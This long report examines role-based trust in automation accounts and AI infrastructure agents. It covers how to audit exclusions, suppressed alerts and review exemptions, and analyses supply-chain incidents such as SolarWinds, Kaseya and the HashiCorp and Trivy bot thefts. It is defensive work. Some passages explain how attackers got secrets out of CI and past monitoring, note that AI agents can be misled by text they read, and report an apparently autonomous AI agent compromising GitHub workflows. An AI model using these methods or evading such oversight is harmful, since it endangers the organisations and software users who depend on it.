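# Role-based trust and the monitoring of infrastructure agents

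## Infrastructure agents and the trust their roles carry

An infrastructure agent is software that maintains other computer systems. It patches servers, moves logs, makes backups, builds programs from source code or installs them. Many infrastructure agents are plain scripts that have run unchanged for years. Others are AI models that receive a task in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. This work often requires broad access, and monitoring it is tedious.

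A nightly backup job must be able to read everything on the machine, including files whose owners have closed them to everyone else, because a backup that leaves files out is not much use. Windows has a special right for this purpose. According to Microsoft's *Back up files and directories*, an account with this right can bypass the permissions on files, folders and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). The bypass works only for programs that request files through the Windows backup interface, but it doesn't limit which files they can read. Linux has a similar arrangement. The manual for restic, an open-source backup program, warns that anyone who can run a copy of the program with the necessary privilege can read most of the system, and it tells administrators to treat the backup account as highly privileged.

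By default, such an account attracts very little attention on Windows. The system can write an entry in its security log for every file that a backup touches, but Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for that setting, gives the default as off. Microsoft also advises administrators to leave it off, because the entries can slow a server down and fill the log with "numerous events of little significance". According to an older edition of *Audit*, a running backup sometimes generates hundreds of events per second.

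Yet Microsoft writes that there is "no way to be sure" whether someone with the backup right is backing data up or stealing it. Further down the audit page, it recommends switching the log on to trace misuse. Each piece of advice makes sense alone, but an administrator who keeps the log off has an account that can read everything and no record of what it read.

### Accounts, roles and permissions

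A backup job runs under an automation account, a login that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person (also called a "service account" or "bot account"). The program logs in with a secret, which is a password, key or token that it stores and presents when another system requires it. Programs also use secrets to sign their output, so that recipients can check where it came from.

Secrets tend to be easier to steal and reuse than a person's login. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US standards agency, notes that a software agent may face a "lower bar for authentication" than a human doing the same administrative work. The agent may need only a key, while the human needs a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Anyone who copies the key can act as the agent.

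Such accounts are used not only for backup but also for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of software whenever its code changes. A CI account may hold the secrets for publishing a release, which would let it affect everyone who installs the product. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) describes AI agents managing the build, test and deployment stages.

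An account's role is the job for which someone has registered it, together with the permissions attached to that job. The usual way of organising roles is role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992 and which became an American national standard in 2004. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, administrators used to write a list of permissions for each user on each system, which was slow and produced mistakes. Under role-based access control, they decide once which permissions a job requires, attach them to a role, and assign accounts to that role. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes only the role assignment. The research firm RTI International estimated in 2010 that NIST's work on the model had saved industry $1.1 billion, and found that most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under it.

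The access model determines only whether an account may perform a given operation on a given object. If a backup account may read a payroll file, the model permits the read whether the account is copying the file to the company's vault or a thief with the account's key is copying it somewhere else. NIST notes more generally that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account has permission to reach.

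In this report, role-based trust means treating an action as safe because of the role of whoever performs it. Whoever grants a permission judges that the job needs the access, and makes that judgement before any of the actions the access later allows. People easily mistake the permission for a judgement that those actions are harmless.

### Three different failures

A monitor is a person, a rule or an AI model that inspects actions and flags suspicious ones. Its scrutiny depends on how often it inspects actions and how suspicious an action must be to get flagged. Role-based trust can lead to fewer inspections or a higher threshold for flagging. The same trust can also lead an administrator to give the account too much access before monitoring begins. The backup job can illustrate all three failures.

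An administrator may give a backup job too much permission by granting it full control of the server, because that is the quickest way to get it working. The job needs to read files, but full control also lets it change and delete them, so a bug in the job or someone who steals its key can destroy the originals along with the copies. restic's manual shows that a backup process on Linux can be allowed to read every file without being able to change any.

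This time the account's permissions are right, but its activity goes uninspected because the per-file log is off. One night the account reads a folder of legal documents three times. No monitor received a record of the reads, so the failure was a lack of inspection rather than a misjudgment.

An analyst may be too trusting of an account because of its role. Suppose logging is on and she sees the backup account send the personnel folder to an address that nobody has used before. She would have made a call if the account belonged to a sales employee, but she closes the alert because the name tells her it is a backup account.

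Accounts of real incidents often combine excessive permissions, inadequate logging and too little suspicion in a phrase such as "the account was over-privileged and nobody noticed", which obscures what to fix. Cutting permissions does little for a backup job that must read everything. More logging doesn't help if an analyst accepts the entries without scrutiny, and a more suspicious analyst cannot act on events that no system recorded. Too little suspicion is the hardest of the three to establish afterwards. Permissions and log settings leave records, but to show that a reviewer was too trusting, an investigator has to know what the reviewer would have done with the same evidence under a different name.

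### Why people trust routine roles

Role-based trust may be partly careless, but it is hard to see how a large organisation could operate without a good deal of it.

The obvious reason is the number of actions. If Microsoft's "hundreds per second" means two hundred, a backup that runs for an hour produces 720,000 events. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to check one night on one server. Microsoft also warns that recording so many events can slow the server, and that an oversized log can do the same.

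Nearly all of those events are harmless, and the role is evidence of that. Reading every file on a server at two in the morning is alarming behavior for a receptionist's account but normal for a backup account. A monitor that treated the two alike would raise an alarm every night until the staff stopped reading its alarms. The monitor should therefore take the role into account, but the role is often treated as evidence that everything the account does is harmless, including actions that the job does not explain.

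Service accounts are numerous even by cautious counts. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, publishes a running total from its own account system, which showed 10,121 service accounts and 38,894 primary accounts, or roughly one service account for every four primary ones. According to CERN's *Your User Account Lifecycle*, each person has exactly one primary account and may create up to twenty service accounts, which are for automation only, so the ratio roughly compares automated accounts with people. It is approximate because some service accounts only hold a shared mailbox for a club, and primary accounts remain for 180 days after their owners leave.

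*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites industry ratios much larger than CERN's, with more than 80 non-human identities per human in one place and as many as 144 in another. The paper's definition includes access tokens, automated workflows and devices as well as service accounts, so a single program can be counted several times. This probably explains part of the gap. The rest may come from differences in which organisations were counted or from the interests of whoever did the counting, but the published ratios do not show which.

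Turnover adds to reviewers' workload. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, followed one organisation's production environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, through about 100 snapshots over roughly a year. About 11,000 non-human identities held permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared or came back into use during the year. No reviewer can know that many accounts individually, so a role label is the natural shorthand.

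The strongest argument is that a script executes the same instructions on every run. Once someone has written a backup script and, ideally, someone has read and tested it, watching its thousandth nightly run teaches a reviewer little beyond what the first few taught. Careful inspection goes into the code instead of the actions, and one reading covers all future runs. This is also a reason to prefer automation to people for sensitive work. Microsoft advises that where backup software runs under its own accounts, only those accounts, and not the IT staff, should hold the backup right.

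This argument holds only if the script is still the one that somebody tested and nothing else uses its account. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes automation accounts that are created outside the procedures for staff who join, move and leave, and that nobody reviews afterwards. A forgotten account with read access to a customer database becomes, in its phrase, a "permanent unmonitored path" to personal data. CERN partly addresses this by reminding departing staff to hand over their service accounts and passing any that remain to the supervisor. Every account then has a recorded owner, though that person may not know what the account does.

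### When an AI model chooses the steps

The reasons for trusting a script apply very differently to an AI model that replaces it and decides for itself how to carry out the task.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect that the scale and range of automated actions could "increase exponentially" as agents make more decisions with little human supervision. This will worsen the shortage of reviewers and increase the pressure to approve routine work with little review, whether or not there is good reason to do so.

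The broader an agent's role, the less a reviewer learns from the fact that an action fits it. A backup script has a narrow job, so many actions would look odd coming from it. An AI agent that keeps servers healthy has a plausible reason to read a configuration file, restart a database, open a network port or create an account, so fewer actions fall outside its role.

The evidence most weakens the argument from repetition. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents built on four models on 200 questions that require facts from several documents, running each question ten times. Identical inputs produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. For one model, the runs had diverged by the second step on about half the tasks. These agents answered questions and did not control servers, and taking a different route to the right answer does no harm.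 But agents were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on questions where they took at most two routes, and only 41 to 65 percent of the time where they took four or more, a gap that remained after Mehta controlled for task difficulty. A monitor could therefore look more closely at an agent that keeps changing its approach.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes consistency in the order in which an agent calls its tools from consistency in the arguments it passes to them, meaning the particular file, address or setting in each call. Its hypothesis is that the order stays much steadier than the arguments. If that also holds for infrastructure work, a reviewer who compares only the sequence of steps could miss important changes. For example, a backup agent might list, compress and upload the files in the same order every night, but one night upload them to the wrong place.

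Testing an AI agent also differs from testing a script, because the test covers only a sample of the agent's behaviour rather than the exact instructions that will run later. What the agent does next depends partly on text it reads as it works. NIST warned in 2020 that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf. Tricking a script this way generally takes a bug, but an AI agent that routinely reads support tickets and error messages can be influenced by whoever writes them.

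Permissions are harder to set for the same reason. Booth and colleagues pose an open question about how to establish least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its present task needs, when the agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator who cannot answer it will be tempted to grant too many permissions. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more. In a post based on those comments, NIST describes many of the difficulties as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

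The old argument from repetition applies in full when an AI model writes a backup script, a person reads and tests it, and the script then runs unchanged every night. It hardly applies when the model decides afresh each night what to copy and where, even though both jobs may run under the same account name and with the same permissions.

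## Finding where a role already lowers scrutiny

Organisations often configure their systems to trust infrastructure agents. For example, an antivirus program skips a folder, an alert closes automatically, or logging is left off. An auditor can find these settings by searching for them.

The auditor lists the automation accounts and their owners, then lists what each account can reach. Using the names from both lists, the auditor searches for every rule that exempts an account, its programs or its folders from inspection.

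### Accounts, owners and reach

The company directory lists some automation accounts, and cloud providers, code-hosting services and databases each keep their own lists. The auditor combines these lists and compares them with several months of login records. An account that logs in but appears on no list needs attention first. Scheduled tasks and CI configuration files are also worth reading because they name the accounts that jobs run under.

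Each entry should name the program that uses the account, the machine it runs on and the person responsible for the account. The auditor can test ownership by asking that person what the account did last week and what would break without it. With turnover like that in the organisation Parisel followed, a list made once would soon be out of date, so a script that rebuilds it every month is more useful than a careful spreadsheet.

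An account's reach is usually wider than its role's permissions, because groups and any secrets the account can read add to it. The auditor should also ask who runs what the agent produces, especially if it builds releases. Some of this access will be unnecessary, but removing it is a separate job. The auditor should review exemptions for the accounts with the widest reach first, starting with an account that can publish software before one that can read only its own folder.

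### Alerts, logins, merges and logs

Analysts suppress an alert when it has gone off many times for a harmless reason. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, argues that having fewer incidents lets a team concentrate on those that might be real threats. The auditor can export the suppression rules, but should also search the detection rules for account names, because an analyst can get the same effect by adding "unless it is the backup account" to a detection rule. To keep a suppression, the owner should produce a recent sample of the hidden alerts and match each one to a job that ran at that time. The suppression should also be specific, because "ignore large transfers from the backup account to the vault" still lets an upload to a new address raise an alarm, while "ignore the backup account" hides it. The auditor should list separately any rules that only raise the threshold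 for an account, because the account's activity is still inspected, though with less suspicion.

Administrators often put the accounts that programs use in a group exempt from extra login checks, because a program can't receive a code on a phone. The auditor should list the group's members and search the login records for successful logins that used only a password or key. The group may also include staff accounts that somebody added in an emergency. The exemption is reasonable if the program can't pass the check and another restriction takes its place, such as accepting a backup program's logins only from the backup server.

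Software teams usually want a second person to review a change before they merge it into the product's code. They often let bots skip this step for routine updates to version numbers and third-party components, so that security fixes don't wait for a reviewer. An auditor can check the code-hosting service's settings for accounts that are allowed to skip review, and the merge history for accounts that have skipped it and bots that have approved other bots' changes. Before keeping the exemption, the auditor should see evidence that the bot can alter only the files its job requires and that automatic tests run before its changes are merged. A change's small size is weak evidence that it is safe, because updating one component's version number can bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code.

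Operators leave logs off because they cost money and fill up with trivia, as with the per-file backup log. The most direct way to find a gap is to have the agent do something harmless and distinctive, such as reading a file created for the test, and then look for the record. The auditor should also check how long the record lasts and whether the agent could delete it. Leaving a log off is defensible if the auditor can answer the same question from another record. For a backup server, a network log of every destination it connects to might be enough.

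### Antivirus exclusions

Antivirus programs mainly check files in real time, when a program opens or writes them, and in scheduled scans of the whole disk. Real-time checks can slow down agents that handle huge numbers of files. Agents also write programs to disk and run them with high privileges, much as malware does, so the antivirus program may block them by mistake.

Vendors therefore publish lists of what to exclude. N-able's *Exclusions for installing the Modern Agent*, which covers a monitoring and patching program, gives false alarms as the reason. Tenable's *Antivirus Exceptions* recommends excluding a patching tool's folders for speed, and describes a secure hash, or digital fingerprint, that protects the files against tampering in transit and in storage. The hash does not help if a file was already malicious when it was hashed.

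Administrators can set exclusions for Microsoft's Defender security products through seven management tools, according to Microsoft, including the Defender portal, PowerShell and Group Policy. It is therefore safer to query the settings in force on each machine and trace every entry back to its source. This may still miss some exclusions, because Defender detects which functions a Windows server performs and adds exclusions to match. Microsoft says these automatic exclusions do not appear in the standard lists in the Windows Security app. They affect only real-time scanning. The auditor also needs to know what each entry covers. For example, when an administrator excludes a process, Defender skips the files that process opens.

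Microsoft's *Exclusions overview* calls exclusions a last resort and tells administrators to remove those they no longer need. To show that an exclusion is still needed, its owner should be able to name the fault it prevents and produce a recent test in which the fault came back when the exclusion was removed. A vendor's list of recommended exclusions is weaker evidence, and both SolarWinds and Microsoft have reversed such recommendations.

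### SolarWinds Orion

SolarWinds sells Orion, a network monitoring platform that often holds privileged credentials for the systems it monitors. In December 2020, TechTarget's *SolarWinds struggles with response to supply chain attack* quoted a SolarWinds support page, last updated on 10 November, that told customers to consider excluding Orion's folders from antivirus and other security software. The stated purpose was to avoid malfunctions and slowdowns. Costin Raiu, who directed Kaspersky's global research team, called the advice "nuts."

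By then attackers had already used Orion's updates to attack its customers. They had broken into SolarWinds' build system and added almost 4,000 lines of code that served as a backdoor, a hidden means of control. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*, they probably inserted it before the final stages of the build, when SolarWinds signs the finished file. The tampered file therefore carried a genuine signature and reached customers as an ordinary update. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the tampered updates dated from March to June 2020 and that the malicious code was not in its source code repository. A careful review of the repository would have missed the backdoor, which weakens the case for inspecting an agent's code instead of its actions.

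None of these accounts shows that the exclusions caused the breach, and the exclusions may have made little difference at first. Microsoft released its detections for the tampered files on 13 December, the day FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) disclosed the campaign, so a Defender scan that summer would probably have missed them. The exclusions mattered more from 13 December, because Defender could now detect the files but could still skip them on a server with the old settings.

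Microsoft began blocking the files three days later. It let customers who could not interrupt Orion exclude the files temporarily, but told anyone who excluded the whole folder to undo this as soon as clean files arrived. It warned that they would otherwise be "leaving a place on your devices for future attacks". The dates also matter for how long to keep logs, because an organisation that installed a tampered update in March needed more than eight months of records to see how the intrusion began.

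SolarWinds has since changed its advice. The January 2025 version of its *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018) describes exclusions as "not necessary" and tells organisations to assess files before excluding them. It also says that the vast majority of Orion installations run alongside antivirus software without any loss of performance. If that was already true in 2020, many customers who followed the earlier advice gave up inspection without gaining any performance. SolarWinds still suggests turning off active scanning during installation if an antivirus product blocks Orion's files. This calls for caution, because a tampered update would arrive during installation.

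### Kaseya VSA

An exclusion played a clearer part in the attack on Kaseya's customers on 2 July 2021. Kaseya's VSA is a remote-management tool in which a central server sends software and instructions to an agent on each machine. Many VSA customers are managed service providers, which run IT for other businesses, so one server may control machines at many firms.

Criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya's VSA servers to send out a fake update containing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) reports that the VSA agent wrote the malicious file into its working folder, which Kaseya required customers to exclude from scanning. The agent then unpacked the file and ran it with system-level privileges. Sophos concludes that the exclusions let the attackers deploy this first program "without scrutiny". Fortinet (2021) reports that Kaseya also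 advised customers to exempt the folder from alerts in their central monitoring systems, so a single recommendation could disable both scanning and alerts.

Early on, Sophos counted more than 70 affected service providers and more than 350 other organisations. By 6 July, the estimate was about 60 direct Kaseya customers and 800 to 1,500 businesses that depended on them, according to press reports cited by Varonis.

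It is less certain that scanning the folder would have stopped the attack. The attackers had encoded the file to get past scanners, and their commands switched off several Defender protections before unpacking it. Still, a number of antimalware products detected the ransomware, and Sophos notes that its own protection against file encryption ignores folder exclusions. Sophos has an interest in selling its product, but a second tool is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's exclusions. According to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, for example, files that Defender's antivirus skips can still trigger alerts from its endpoint detection system, which watches behaviour on the machine.

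Unlike SolarWinds, Kaseya did not reverse its advice. Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps*, an undated help page, lists the agent's working folder first among the needed exclusions. It tells administrators to exclude every working folder if a machine has several agents.

### Exchange Server

For years Microsoft told customers to exclude certain folders and processes on Exchange, its email server, from antivirus scans. In Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (February 2023), the Exchange team asked them to remove four of these exclusions. Two covered folders that hold web server files, and the other two covered the web server's worker process and PowerShell, the Windows tool for running administrative scripts.

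The team's reasons were that Exchange no longer needed these exclusions and that keeping them might prevent the detection of backdoor modules and web shells (malicious scripts that let an attacker control a server through a web page). It called these the most common security issues. The PowerShell exclusion was especially broad because Defender would skip the files PowerShell opened, and PowerShell will run any script it receives, including an attacker's.

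The team had tested removing the exclusions only on Exchange Server 2019 with current updates and Microsoft Defender, where it did not affect performance or stability. For the 2016 and 2013 versions, the team said it believed removal was safe, and asked customers to restore the exclusions and report the problem if anything broke.

Microsoft kept many other Exchange exclusions. Its *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers* warns that an antivirus program might lock or quarantine a database or log file that Exchange needs to change, which can lead to data loss. The reversal therefore restores scanning where attackers tend to plant code but leaves Exchange's databases exempt.

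Advice for related products has not always kept up. Microsoft's *Certain folders may have to be excluded from antivirus scanning*, its list for the document-sharing server SharePoint, still includes a folder of temporary web files that the Exchange team dropped, as well as a folder called Web Server Extensions. In July 2025 attackers broke into SharePoint servers that organisations ran themselves. In *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft told defenders to look for a malicious file in a subfolder of Web Server Extensions. For recent versions of SharePoint, even the narrower exclusion that Microsoft offers as an alternative covers that subfolder, though Microsoft does not report that an exclusion hid the file from anyone's scanner.

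### Exclusions that prevent outages

Administrators defend exclusions as a way to prevent outages and slowdowns, and the Exchange databases show that they can be right. Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers* warns that scanning certain Windows security databases can corrupt them. Microsoft's *Recommended antivirus exclusions for Configuration Manager site servers, site systems, and clients*, which covers a tool for managing fleets of computers, lists failed software installations, inaccurate inventories and file backlogs as problems that scanning can cause. An auditor who deleted every exclusion at once would probably cause some of these faults. But Microsoft presents the Configuration Manager exclusions as a temporary test and says that, if they help, the administrator should ask the vendor for instructions or an updated antivirus program.

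Often a narrower exclusion will prevent the same fault. If one file triggers a false alarm, an administrator can approve that file by its hash, as Microsoft allowed for the Orion files. This doesn't exempt other files in the same folder. If Kaseya's customers had been able to approve only the agent's own files by hash, the exclusion would not have covered the ransomware.

Where an exclusion is needed to prevent slowdowns, Microsoft's *Contextual file and folder exclusions* describes how to limit it to one kind of scan, or to files that a particular program opens. An ordinary exclusion applies to every scan, but an administrator can instead stop real-time checks on a busy folder and keep it in the scheduled scans. If the exclusion is limited to one program, Defender still checks the folder when other programs use it. Limiting an exclusion by program would have been a weak defence in the Kaseya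 attack, because the trusted agent itself wrote the malicious file.

Scheduled scans work best against files that stay in place for a long time. The tampered Orion files sat on some servers for months, so a nightly scan could have found them once Defender had a detection. In the Kaseya commands that Sophos published, the attackers waited about 94 minutes between placing the file and unpacking it. A daily scan at a random time would have had about a one-in-fifteen chance of running in that window, when the file was still encoded. Real-time scanning therefore matters most in folders where an agent writes and runs new programs.

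Expiry dates help catch exclusions that are no longer needed. Removing an exclusion automatically could stop a server in the middle of the night, so the date should trigger a test instead. The owner lifts the exclusion on one machine during working hours and renews it only if the fault returns. An event can replace the date. Microsoft, for example, tied the end of the Orion exclusion to the arrival of clean files.

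### A completed audit

The agents in the table below are invented, but two of their exclusions resemble real ones. Commvault's *Antivirus Exclusions for Windows* asks customers not to run scheduled scans during backups, so they can scan at another time. Citrix's *Antivirus Exclusions*, for a program that collects performance and security data, covers both script files and the queue of data waiting to be sent. Scripts can carry out an attacker's instructions, so whether to exclude them should be decided separately from whether to exclude the queue.

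| | Backup | Log collection | Release building |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Head of storage | Left in March; the operations manager takes over | Lead build engineer |
| **Reach** | Reads all files on 40 servers; writes to the vault | Reads logs and runs scripts on 300 machines | Reads source code; holds the signing key; publishes to customers |
| **Antivirus exclusion** | Covers every file the backup program opens, in all scans. Last month's test without it doubled the backup time. **Narrow:** real-time checks only, with a daily scan at noon. | Covers the whole program folder. The only evidence is a vendor's list. **Narrow:** scan the scripts; exempt the data queue for 60 days, then test. | Covers the build folder. Nobody recorded a reason. **Remove** on one build server for two weeks and measure build times. |
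| **Suppressed alerts** | Hides all "large transfer" alerts. A sample of 50 matched scheduled jobs. **Narrow:** transfers to the vault only. | None found. | Hides "new program on disk" alerts. No sample exists. **Restore** the alerts and review two weeks of them. |
| **Login exemption** | Needs no phone code; can log in only from the backup server. **Keep.** | Needs no phone code; logged in twice from a laptop in May. **Investigate today** and replace the key. | Needs no phone code; can log in from any address. **Narrow:** build servers only. |
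| **Unreviewed merges** | None; a person reviews every script change. | A bot merges changes to the collection scripts. **Require review.** | A bot merges version numbers. All 30 sampled changes touched one file. **Keep**, and block changes to other files. |
| **Missing logs** | Per-file log is off; network log lasts 12 months. **Keep off**, and alert on new destinations. | The agent can delete its own activity log. **Copy** the log to a server outside its reach. | Build logs last 30 days. **Extend** to 12 months. |
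| **Next review** | In six months | In one month | In two weeks |

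## How trusted automation accounts have caused harm

In past cases of harm by trusted agents, someone stole or imitated the agent's account, the agent read text that misled it, or the agent did damage without any attacker. The evidence is best for stolen accounts, partly because several of the victims develop their software in public, where outside researchers can read the logs. A similar theft from a private project might never become known, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how common each threat is.

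An attacker who steals an automation account immediately has its permissions. The SolarWinds attackers first had to tamper with a build system, and the Kaseya attackers first had to exploit a flaw in a server.

### The HashiCorp bots

On 5 December 2026, two of HashiCorp's bot accounts uploaded code for stealing secrets to 12 of the company's public code repositories on GitHub. HashiCorp, which IBM owns, makes tools for running cloud systems. They include Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from written descriptions, and Vault, which stores secrets.

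The security company Aikido published the first public report, *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, two days later. Singh (2026) reconstructed the attack from GitHub's logs in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*. One bot normally automated Vault's releases, and the other kept documentation in sync between repositories. The bots pushed the first malicious code at 13:59 UTC and the last at 19:54.

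The attackers stole the secrets without needing anyone to accept their code. Developers on GitHub usually make a change on a branch, a separate line of work, and merge it into the main code after review. But GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, runs workflow files stored in the repository with the code, and a new branch can include its own workflow file. Both bots had write access, and when they pushed a branch, GitHub ran the workflow in it and supplied the repository secrets that the workflow referenced. This happened before the review that protects the main code, which takes place at the merge.

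In two of the Terraform repositories, the attackers used the project's existing test job instead of adding a workflow. They opened a pull request, which asks a project to merge a branch, containing a new test file that the job ran automatically. According to Singh, the bots closed three pull requests unmerged within 18 minutes, deleted the branches within minutes of using them, and left every main branch unchanged. Someone who checked only the merged code the next morning would have seen no sign of the attack.

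The attackers made some effort to make their activity look routine. They called the first workflow "docs-check" and wrote it to report success whatever happened. Later they seem to have stopped trying. One pull request had the word "probe" in its title, and the last workflow had "exfil", short for exfiltration, in its name.

Singh and Aikido differ on how many repositories lost secrets. Singh found four whose secrets reached the attackers' servers, and a fifth where a workflow had packed release and signing credentials into a downloadable file. Aikido counted at least six and thought a seventh very likely. Singh's four are the repositories whose logs show a reply from the attackers' server. That is a strict test, but two of the four are not among Aikido's six. Together the two lists name eight repositories, excluding Aikido's probable seventh.

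The researchers agree more closely on what the secrets were for. *HashiCorp Holds Releases after Signing Credentials Stolen* (gHale, 2026) summarises Aikido's list, which includes HashiCorp's release keys, credentials for its signing service, and a token for the registry from which Terraform users download components. Together these would let someone build, sign and publish a release. The attackers also took a token for the company's developer website, which might have let them change the download links and installation instructions there. Aikido found no malicious code in any release, on any main branch or on the live website, but warned that a valid signature will not prove a new release is genuine until HashiCorp replaces the credentials.

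In *HCSEC-2026-64*, a bulletin dated 7 December 2026, HashiCorp says it identified potentially malicious activity in its CI systems on 5 December and took steps to contain it. The company reports no evidence so far that anyone compromised its published releases. It restricted new releases while it replaced credentials, and advised customers to pause automated upgrades. The bulletin describes "potential unauthorized access" to the credentials for building, signing and distributing software, but doesn't confirm the theft or mention the bots.

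HashiCorp noticed the same day, which is fast given that the tampered SolarWinds updates went undetected for months. But the company has not said what alerted it or at what hour, so it is unclear whether anyone intervened while the bots were still pushing code.

*HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems* (Otto, 2026) lists three defences that worked, based on Aikido's research. GitHub gives running jobs temporary identity tokens, and the attackers' scripts tried to use these to reach HashiCorp's internal secrets server, which refused connections from GitHub's machines. Amazon's token service rejected attempts to take on HashiCorp's cloud roles. GitHub's detection of suspicious workflows held some of the runs. The first two defences worked without anyone having to find the bots' behaviour odd.

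Network controls also hindered the attackers. When their outbound connections timed out, they wrote the secrets to files attached to the CI run, and later to the job logs. Singh points out that controls on outbound traffic cannot detect either method. A record of network destinations may be enough for a backup server, but a CI account can publish a secret without contacting any new address.

Excess permission is the easiest failure to show. According to ThreatRoundup's *HashiCorp’s Own Bots Were Turned on Its Release Signing Keys* (2026), which summarises Aikido's report, the Vault release bot also opened pull requests in other repositories, and the documentation bot pushed to the repository of Packer, a tool for building machine images. Singh's log lists one of those pull requests in Terraform's Azure component. HashiCorp may have had reasons for such wide write access, but releasing Vault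 doesn't obviously require it. There was also no requirement for anyone to inspect a bot's code before it ran with access to secrets.

The reports of the attack don't show whether anyone trusted the bots too much. None describes a person or a rule that let one of the pushes through because it came from a bot. It is also unclear how the intrusion began. Oliver Smith, a researcher at Aikido, told Otto that the attack was probably "the middle slice of a larger intrusion" and that someone had compromised the bots earlier, outside Aikido's view.

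### Two earlier thefts

In March 2025, attackers stole one bot's token and used another bot's name to attack tj-actions/changed-files, a small component that lists the files a code change modifies. More than 23,000 repositories ran it in their CI. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, traced the attack to the personal access token of a bot account that the project's maintainer used to look after the repository. Such a token is a secret that carries the permissions of its account.

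Sharma did not know how the attackers had obtained the token. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the leak to a second component, reviewdog/action-setup. The attackers had planted code in that component, and the code exposed the token when tj-actions ran the component in its own CI. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says only that the reviewdog compromise may have enabled the tj-actions one.

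The attackers then wrote a malicious commit (a recorded change to the code) and listed its author as Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to third-party components. Unit 42 reports that they added the commit to a pull request that the real Renovate had opened. The repository merged it automatically, as its maintainers had configured it to do. Sharma's account, first published on the day of the attack, describes a commit made outside the repository and does not mention the pull request. Both accounts say the attackers then moved the project's version labels to point to the malicious commit. Projects that requested an old, familiar version got the malicious code instead, which printed their secrets in their build logs. Anyone could read those secrets if the project was public.

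A monitoring product from Sharma's company, StepSecurity, caught the attack when a workflow contacted an unexpected network address. StepSecurity has an interest in promoting this account, but Unit 42 also credits StepSecurity's researchers with the detection. The product compared the workflow's traffic with previously observed traffic, so it could detect the attack without assessing whether Renovate was trustworthy.

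If Unit 42 is right that the pull request was merged automatically, tj-actions is the clearest case of missing inspection. The maintainers had decided in advance that nobody needed to read such pull requests, so no reviewer had a chance to question this one. Unit 42 also notes that GitHub's audit log does not record changes to version labels for organisations on the free tier. The attackers had used such changes to plant their code in the reviewdog component.

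The evidence that the bot had excess permission is weaker, because a bot that maintains a repository needs to write to it. The problem was that third-party code running in CI could reach the bot's token. The maintainers later said they would stop using personal access tokens in all their projects, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*.

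A year later, attackers used a stolen bot account, Aqua Security's aqua-bot, to publish a malicious version of Trivy, the company's open-source scanner for security flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's CI and extracted a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used aqua-bot to trigger the release automation that published the malicious version. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related component.

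The malicious component stole secrets first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but three days later the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial product, which it builds on separate systems. The company adds new Trivy code to that product only after a delay and a security review.

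Part of the February attack may have been the work of an AI agent. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a campaign by a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous security research agent, and lists Aqua among the targets. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* connects that campaign to the stolen bot, aqua-bot. On 28 February, aqua-bot created branches in the Trivy repository named with the same unusual pair of emoji that the campaign's account had used in its pull requests.

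BoostSecurity also provides evidence that the aqua-bot token had excess permissions. The token had some administrator rights across Aqua's whole open-source organisation, and at least 33 workflows used it. It is hard to protect such a token because a flaw in any one of those workflows may expose it. It is probably also hard to replace, since each workflow that depends on it could stop working. That might explain an incomplete clean-up, though Aqua does not say so.

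BoostSecurity calls the emoji branches a clear signal that someone had taken over the account. A release bot has no ordinary reason to create them, though they are easier to interpret in hindsight. The Trivy team responded to the wider incident the next day, so its staff were not simply ignoring the bot. Neither report shows whether the team would have responded more quickly or thoroughly if the same activity had come from a person's account.

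### Borrowed names

Attackers can exploit trust in a bot without gaining access to its account. In July 2023, attackers added malicious code to hundreds of GitHub repositories in commits that appeared to come from Dependabot, GitHub's own tool for updating third-party components. *Surprise*, by Checkmarx, a company that sells code-security tools, reports that the attackers logged in with personal access tokens they had stolen from human developers, then entered Dependabot's name as the commit author.

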